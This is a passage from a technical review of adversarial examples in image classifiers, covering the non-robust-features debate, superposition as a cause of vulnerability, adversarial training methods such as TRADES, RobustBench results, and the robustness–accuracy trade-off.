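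Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible rule and nothing useful from the perturbations. Even with ordinary PGD, his network did better on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the correct ones (23.7%), the reverse of what Ilyas's group found. Whether a network relies more on faint patterns or visible ones seems to depend on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

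He also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

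Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing defects in networks won't remove those. They add that Nakkiran's images support their explanation of transfer, because the examples that don't transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing.

Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to be informative about a particular dataset. For any robust feature, one can construct another that matches it on every real image but differs on images very close to them. Goh (2019) makes a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showing that a robust feature combined with a useless, fragile quantity counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas's group concede that their definition allows this but argue that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label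 result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the network would learn the wrong labels from the robust part.

### Measuring the split

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot in one network's weights without changing any predictive pattern in the image. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. They then calculated

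(distance between the average outputs for the original and altered images) / (typical distance for ordinary images of the two classes).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value of 1 means the four networks react as strongly to the perturbation as to a real change of class, and a value near zero means they hardly react. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. We can treat these attacks as bugs.

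| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not listed |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not listed |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not listed | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not listed | 3.5% |

At the standard budget, nearly all the successful attacks on the ordinary network changed patterns that the other networks also used, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network did not. At small budgets, the results depend on the cut-off. With a stricter limit of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 falls from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford's group accept that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

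These figures cover only the adversarial examples that PGD tends to find. At a budget of 8/255, Crawford's group classed only 0.2% of examples as bugs, but Nakkiran's attack found a bug for almost every image. The measure also can't distinguish patterns in the data from quirks that all five networks share because they have the same architecture and training method.

The distinction matters in practice because a training method can remove many defects of individual networks without making the learned features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% with the 0.10 limit. But the average perturbation needed to change the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

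### Do other ways of learning use the same patterns?

The networks so far all learned from labelled images, but Li and colleagues also tried three methods that learn features without labels. Contrastive learning gives similar representations to different crops and recolourings of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They trained each on a robust or non-robust version of CIFAR-10, fitted a linear classifier to the representations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got from the original images. Across the four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

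"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning and not "real" features. This goes too far, because a pattern can predict the class even if a method that never sees labels ignores it. In the paper's non-robust images, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and only a faint alteration matches the label. A method trained without labels has little reason to represent that alteration instead of the visible content.

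Their transfer results are harder to explain with the data-based account. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised network and a contrastive one, even when both were ResNet-50s. Patterns in the images are therefore probably not the whole explanation. For adversarial examples to transfer, networks must also learn to use the same patterns, and this seems to depend more on the training objective than on the architecture.

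### Robust and fragile features overlap

In their experiments, Ilyas's group treat robust and non-robust features as separable, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, helps to predict "dog" and is easy to disturb, but it is part of something people recognise. Gao's group similarly describe non-robust features as fragments of robust ones.

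Springer's group trained networks on altered images with random or shifted labels, so that only non-robust features should have been useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only a robust network's features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should have been no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With random labels it was between 21.4% and 23.4%, but leakage of the kind Goh found could account for that. With shifted labels, which rule out leakage, it was only 11.1% to 14.3%. The two kinds of feature seem to overlap, but this experiment provides only modest evidence that they do.

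Crawford and colleagues found other signs of overlap when they studied why robust datasets work so poorly at 8/255. More than 90% of the successful attacks changed patterns that other networks trained on the same robust dataset also used, although the researchers had expected bugs to be responsible. When they rebuilt images from the features of a network trained on a robust dataset, the results looked like those from an ordinary network. They argue that a robust feature has many useful but fragile parts, which ordinary training can learn even from images selected for robust features.

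How well an attack transfers between networks may also depend on how much their features overlap. Springer and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 58.3% on images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% when the features came from a very slightly robust network. Attacks made on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially when they aimed for a particular wrong answer. Networks therefore seem to share moderately fragile features more than the most fragile ones.

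### Errors, or regularities that people cannot see?

A pattern that predicts the class of new images isn't random noise, but it may not be a property of the objects either. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that it may instead be an artefact. We can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light was, but the lens produced the flare, and nothing in the scene looks like it. However, a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Some birds, for example, see colour contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

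Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally, so something else must explain why we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had worked for our ancestors. Networks don't share that history, and Buckner argues that we can't dismiss their patterns just because we don't see them.

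One test of a pattern is whether it still helps when conditions change. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. On tissue images, the ordinary network was more accurate on the standard test set (88.55% against 76.08%) but much less accurate after blurring, noise and similar corruptions (24.89% against 45.78%). Many of the patterns it used may depend on how the images were recorded and processed. But corruptions also destroy real fine detail, so this result doesn't show that the patterns were artefacts.

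Fragile patterns might also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that 4.3% to 5.0% of ImageNet test images fooled an ordinary network but not a slightly robust one. Removing fine detail from these images corrected 31.8% of one ordinary network's errors. But the researchers had selected images that the network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from this group and added nearly as many new ones, as we might expect if many of them were close to a decision boundary.

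Buckner recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether we can use it to intervene in the world as well as to predict. The patterns found by Ilyas's group do well on the first test when only the architecture changes, but poorly when the learning method changes too.

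## Do they arise because networks store more features than they have dimensions?

The account based on non-robust features concerns which patterns a network learns, but how its layers store those patterns could also matter. A layer has a fixed number of dimensions and may have to represent many more features than that. It can do so only if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Changing one feature then slightly alters the values the network reads for others, and an attacker may be able to add up many of these side effects. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed this explanation, though the paper is mainly about why single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things.

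### Storing features in overlapping directions

Suppose each feature i has its own direction vᵢ, of length 1, in a layer's representation. The representation of an input is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value aᵢ for that input:

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

The next layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own value. The rest is interference from the other features, each of which contributes its value multiplied by its overlap with feature j. Perpendicular directions don't overlap, so they cause no interference, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m of them.

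A layer can store more than m features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Many features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and an absent feature has a value of zero, so it doesn't interfere with the others. The network can remove the small remaining interference by subtracting a threshold and replacing negative results with zero.

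Elhage's group showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When all five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

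### How negligible overlaps add up

Suppose a layer stores 401 features in 200 dimensions, so that any two feature directions overlap by about 0.05, some positively and some negatively. The network labels an image "dog" if its reading of the dog feature exceeds 0.5. In a photograph of a cat, the dog feature is zero and eight other features have a value of 1. Their interference can add at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to the reading, so the network doesn't label the photograph "dog".

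An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.03 can add only 0.03 to the reading by raising the dog feature itself. Moving each of the other 400 features by 0.03, in whichever direction raises the reading, adds 400 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.6. If the interference in the original photograph canceled out, the reading is now 0.63 and the network classifies the photograph as a dog. Each of the other features contributed only 0.0015, and random changes of the same size would typically have added about 0.03 in total.

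How much interference helps the attacker depends on the norm used to limit the feature changes. In this example, which limits each feature separately, interference makes the attack 21 times as effective. If the limit were on the ℓ2 length of all the feature changes together, the best attack would be only √(1 + 400 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.4 times as effective as changing the dog feature alone. When feature directions are evenly spread, this ℓ2 factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension. Real attackers control pixels rather than features, so the effect of a limit on pixel changes also depends on the earlier layers.

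Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with ℓ2 perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input. They had to calculate the attacks from the weights, because very sparse features left most units at zero and masked the gradients. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that the squared error of a simple linear reading grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the problem in real networks comes from superposition.

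### Cause and effect in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a bolder claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Making features rarer led the networks to store more of them per dimension, and the same kind of attack then did more damage. Vulnerability dipped only where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with just one other.

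Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so differences in robustness may not come only from how many features the networks store. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active units give an attacker less gradient to follow. They also ran the experiment in reverse by training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks and were harder to attack. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

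They conclude that superposition affects robustness and that robustness affects superposition. The evidence for the second claim comes from adversarial training, which could change both at once. Many of the robust networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would lead us to expect, so robustness can't depend only on the number of features per dimension.

### Predicting the attack from the directions

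The arrangement of the features also matters, according to Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks on an artificial classification task in which each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the true class after every attack, which nobody can do exactly for photographs.

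The network compresses the input x into a shorter list, h = Wₑx, and the score of class c is w_c·h. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the scores of a target class t and the source class s by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when

δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The trained networks stored the evidence for each class in nearly the same direction they used to read its score, so the best change to the evidence for class i is proportional to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s).

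One of their examples compares two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. Both put class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), but the first puts class 3 halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), and the second puts it at (0.71, −0.71). The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and 0 on the first network, and −1, 1 and −1.41 on the second. The largest change on the second network is therefore to the evidence for class 3, which has no bearing on whether class 1 or class 2 has the higher total. An attack of the same length has 1.41 times the effect on the second network, although both networks have the same number of features per dimension.

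Stevinson's group compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. These high values are weaker evidence than they look because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD should roughly follow in any linear network, with or without superposition.

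Experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. These drops may be partly because the two largest totals tend to be closer together when there are more classes.

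Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples but not necessary. The linear digit classifiers that Szegedy's group fooled are evidence that it isn't necessary, since they had no hidden layer in which to pack features.

### Why the same attack works on different networks

Superposition could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Features that often occur together would often interfere with each other, so training tends to put them in directions that limit the interference. If the data contain many such correlations, separately trained networks have little freedom in how they arrange their features and should develop the same weak points.

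Stevinson's group tested this by changing the correlations in their artificial data and comparing 45 pairs of networks in each condition:

| Which classes' evidence tends to occur together | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours, with all classes in a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

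The similarity compares the angles between class directions, so rotating a whole arrangement doesn't change it. Applying a rotation Q to both the stored and the read directions doesn't change the best attack either, because (QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

But two networks can share adversarial examples even if they arrange their features differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks whose representations differ by any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the directions as well as rotate them. If the second network's final weights undo the map, both networks give the same output for every input, so every attack on the input transfers perfectly, even though the angles between features may be quite different in the two networks. A perturbation added directly to the first network's representation usually won't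 work on the second.

Gupta's group found the same contrast among ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Input perturbations usually worked nearly as well on other networks, while hidden-layer perturbations transferred much less often. The group allowed very large changes, with a limit of at least 0.25 for each number, so the results provide little evidence about invisible perturbations.

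The outputs of two networks must respond to the input in the same way. Similar feature arrangements can produce this shared response, and the table shows that correlated data can produce similar arrangements. This explanation is compatible with the one based on non-robust features.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then moved to photographs, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. This layer had between two and ten dimensions for the ten classes. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. They then compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the source and target classes. For example, one attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and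 lowered the score for "horse".

The average correlation between the two patterns was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100. Part of the high correlation with two dimensions is automatic, because all the class directions lie in a plane and any successful attack must move the representation in a direction that favours the target over the source. If the classes were spread evenly, random movements that favoured the target over the source would give an average correlation of about 0.64.

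These correlations describe the form of an attack but not how easily it succeeds. When the researchers measured accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255, removing the bottleneck hardly helped:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The researchers use this table to argue that vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. The table is also evidence against superposition among the classes as the main cause, because with ten dimensions the class directions overlapped far less and the network was still almost as easy to fool. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change, or something else.

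They found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the representation mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that this common technique may create vulnerabilities. The correlations alone can't establish that, since attacks could change form without becoming easier.

### Estimating superposition inside real networks

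Superposition is hard to measure in earlier layers because nobody knows the true features. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each representation from only a few of them. Gorton and Lewis applied this method to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. With the number of directions per image held fixed, the autoencoder rebuilt the representations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because representations that pack in more features should be harder to rebuild from a few directions.

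The error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for it to fall, but robust networks may have simpler representations. If a representation varies in only eight directions, an autoencoder can rebuild it perfectly from eight, whether or not the features overlap. Adversarial training also changed only the proxy, and the researchers had no way to change superposition in a ResNet-18 and see whether robustness followed.

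They also found that images altered by PGD activated many more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did, with an average of 351 instead of 126 in the last group of layers. Interference would have this effect, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary representations might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar representation. A comparison with random noise would help distinguish these explanations.

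Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference builds up as each layer passes its errors to the next. This matters because a single layer may not amplify an ℓ2 attack by much. Packing 1,000 evenly spread class directions into the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's final representation amplifies the attack by a factor of only 1.4. Eighteen layers that each amplified it by 1.4 would together amplify it more than 400 times, but only if each layer's errors lined up with the next layer's weak points.

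Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A hundred equally active features count as 100. If one of them accounts for half the activity and the rest share the other half equally, the hundred count as about 20. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated with the correct values at 0.94.

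Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features on easy two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones. The increase disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide. They suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks without it must drop some.

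This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness requires giving up superposition. But F measures how evenly a network spreads its activity over the autoencoder's features and doesn't directly measure how much their directions overlap. A network could use more features and still arrange them in a way that makes it less vulnerable. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is across deep networks.

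### Does adversarial training leave fewer features to pack?

Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same dimensions.

He tested this with the same kind of small network, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. He multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four sparsity levels he tried, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

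The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. At the highest sparsity, an input typically contains three active strong features with values near 5.7 and seven active weak ones near 0.19. The attack could be a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.95, while the weak features together have a length of about 0.5. An attacker could outweigh all of them, so the network loses little by ignoring them. The weak features also didn't predict a class, unlike non-robust features in photographs, because the task was to reconstruct the inputs. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up only approximates the original idea. He also chose sparsity levels from a range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training.

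The proposal is still plausible, and it would change how we interpret the ResNet-18 results. If adversarial training makes a network robust by removing fragile features, it would also reduce superposition, so robust networks would have less superposition even if superposition had never made them vulnerable.

### An experiment that could show the cause

Separating these possibilities would require reducing superposition in a full-size network without using adversarial examples, keeping its features and clean accuracy about the same, and then attacking it. Bereska and colleagues suggest constraining superposition through the architecture, for instance with units designed to respond to one feature each.

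In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 without labels and prevented negative values in its representation, which makes each unit respond mostly to one kind of image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a linear classifier using these features was about as accurate as one using ordinary features (66.7% against 66.8%). It handled random noise in the images better, and was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one when 90% of the training labels were wrong. But random noise and wrong labels are not adversarial attacks, and a network whose units each respond to one thing may still have overlapping features.

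The test would need adaptive attacks, since forcing most units to zero can mask gradients, as it did for Elhage's group. It should also measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network. If it only measured accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, both networks might score 0%, and the test would miss an increase in the smallest perturbation from 0.5/255 to 1/255. Such an increase would be good evidence that superposition was part of the cause.

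A comparison within one network might be easier to interpret. In their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. A test in a full-size network would protect a few randomly chosen features at every layer by keeping their directions perpendicular to all others, and let the rest overlap. If interference causes the errors, attacks on the protected features should need larger perturbations than attacks on similar unprotected features in the same network.

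## What does adversarial training change, and how far has it got?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against these attacks. Researchers generate new attacks on the training images at each step and train the network to classify the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained this way is still 73.71% accurate under attacks that stay within the standard limit on image changes, while an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Robust networks also respond to patterns that look more meaningful to people. But they take roughly ten times as much computation to train and usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

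### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains it. If training brought this quantity close to zero, the network would resist nearly every permitted perturbation, including ones that no existing attack can find.

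For CIFAR-10, each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against the current network, moving every colour value by two levels at a time.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from new random points.

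Each weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, because the gradient at that point also gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Neural networks don't meet either condition exactly, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

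The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry's group trained networks with the one-step attack and a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that attack produces but still failed against PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks could learn to classify unaltered images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label.

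The effect of this training on the features a model uses is easiest to see in a linear classifier. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every score. Giving weight to a pixel then helps only if the pixel's average evidence for the class is larger than ε. In the earlier example of a faint pattern, each pixel differed from the average by two levels and the attacker could change it by eight. Each unit of weight therefore adds two to the average score but lets the attacker subtract eight, so the best weight is zero and the classifier ignores the pattern, even though it is useful on unaltered images.

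### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two groups. Some images are already misclassified before the attack. Others are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each group its own term in the loss:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

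Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the KL term penalises any change in the network's output when an image is attacked. The KL term doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

The number β sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it to 5 added six points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On handwritten digits, which are easier, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. *SORA* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training,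 still uses the setting that Zhang's group recommended for CIFAR-10, with β = 6 and ten attack steps.

These attack steps account for most of the computation. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards and backwards once to find the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to find the gradient for the pixels, so training takes about eight times as much computation with seven steps and about eleven times as much with ten. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times. Three of the faster methods have robust accuracies between 43.21% and 44.83% on RobustBench, similar to the network from Mądry's group but well below the current best.

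### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows selected networks from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, all tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry's group | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Trained with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
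| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Larger network, extra images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES shows why progress in robustness should be measured with a common test. Zhang's group had measured 56.43% accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08%.

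Adversarial changes still make even the 2024 network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Much of the progress since 2019 has come with larger networks and more training images, and the paper that introduced the current leading network uses scaling laws to estimate how much this approach can improve robustness.

The record seems to have stalled. The page for Croce and colleagues' leaderboard software still listed 73.71% as the best result in May 2026. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. This may partly reflect fewer submissions rather than a lack of better networks.

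Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. For ImageNet, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. The best network in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison had an accuracy of 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack.

The ImageNet figure may be too high. That network uses MeanSparse, an operation added after training that removes small deviations of each feature from its average. On three CIFAR networks with the same addition, attacks adapted to it lowered the AutoAttack score by 2.2 to 3.1 points, leaving all three slightly below the same networks without MeanSparse. Bunzel's comparison uses only AutoAttack, so it doesn't show whether the ImageNet score would fall too.

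### Gradients and features that people can recognise

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which parts of an image affect the network's answer most, and it can be displayed as a picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that these pictures looked mostly like noise for ordinary networks, but followed visible features such as the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones.

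The proposed explanation is that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them has to stop using many of the patterns people can't see. Experiments on whole representations suggest that people use many of the patterns that remain, though the training doesn't guarantee this.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50s with and without adversarial attacks and tried to reconstruct images from the networks' last hidden layer. Like Ilyas's group, they changed a starting image until its representation matched that of a target image. With an ordinary network the result still looked like the starting image, while with a robust network it looked like the target, though not in every detail. Reconstruction with the robust network worked even when the process started from random noise or the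 target belonged to a class the network had never seen.

Even if a robust network can't respond to small changes, so that any successful reconstruction has to involve large ones, those large changes could still have looked like static. Engstrom's group also found that matching the target's representation closely required changes much larger than those used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the range in which the network had learned to be stable.

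They then altered images to raise one number in the representation at a time. In robust networks, this produced recognisable patterns, and raising a given number produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. The test photographs with the highest values for that number also contained the pattern. In ordinary networks, the results were mostly unintelligible.

### Does better alignment mean more robustness?

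Researchers judged most of this evidence by looking at pictures, but later studies have measured the link. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares each network's gradient with the direction in which a small change would make the image most typical of real images. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, very robust networks also lost accuracy and had less of this similarity. More robustness therefore doesn't always make gradients more meaningful.

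Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tested whether gradient alignment could be used to rank models without attacking them. For each image, they kept only the signs of the gradient values, found the edges in the resulting map, and measured how well these lined up with the edges in the image. A model's score is the average over a few images, which don't need labels and don't have to resemble the images the model normally classifies.

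They tested 38 models, from ordinary image classifiers to large models that answer questions about pictures. With ten images, the scores ranked 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as attacks did, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a single image, agreement was 78.29%. Scrambling the positions of the gradient values without changing the values themselves reduced agreement substantially, so the agreement depends partly on their spatial pattern.

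The result is weaker for the five large vision-language models, where agreement was about 73% across only ten pairs. The method has 4,608 possible settings, and choosing the best ones using the correct ranking raised average agreement to 97.82%. But with so many settings and so few models, some settings are bound to fit well by chance.

Checking whether a gradient matches edges is also a limited test of whether it is meaningful to people, because a gradient could score well by following the outline of a tree in the background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a general theoretical link between this alignment and robustness. Their test supports a correlation that could help in choosing models to examine more closely, but it doesn't show that making gradients more meaningful would make a network robust.

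### Must robustness reduce clean accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues built a task in which making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η for one class and −η for the other.

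Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

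"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that, for a simple synthetic task, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have no more than 19% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

The reason is that the attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct then looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. These two inputs need different answers, so the classifier can't get both right. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as misleading ones (95% against 5%), so the classifier loses 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it gains by overruling the strong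 feature.

This argument requires that small changes can make one class look like another. Yang's group found that images from different classes were more than 2ε apart, which suggests that this isn't true of ordinary photographs. Tsipras's group accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for real datasets. They argue that current networks would still lose accuracy if part of it comes from fragile features that adversarial training removes.

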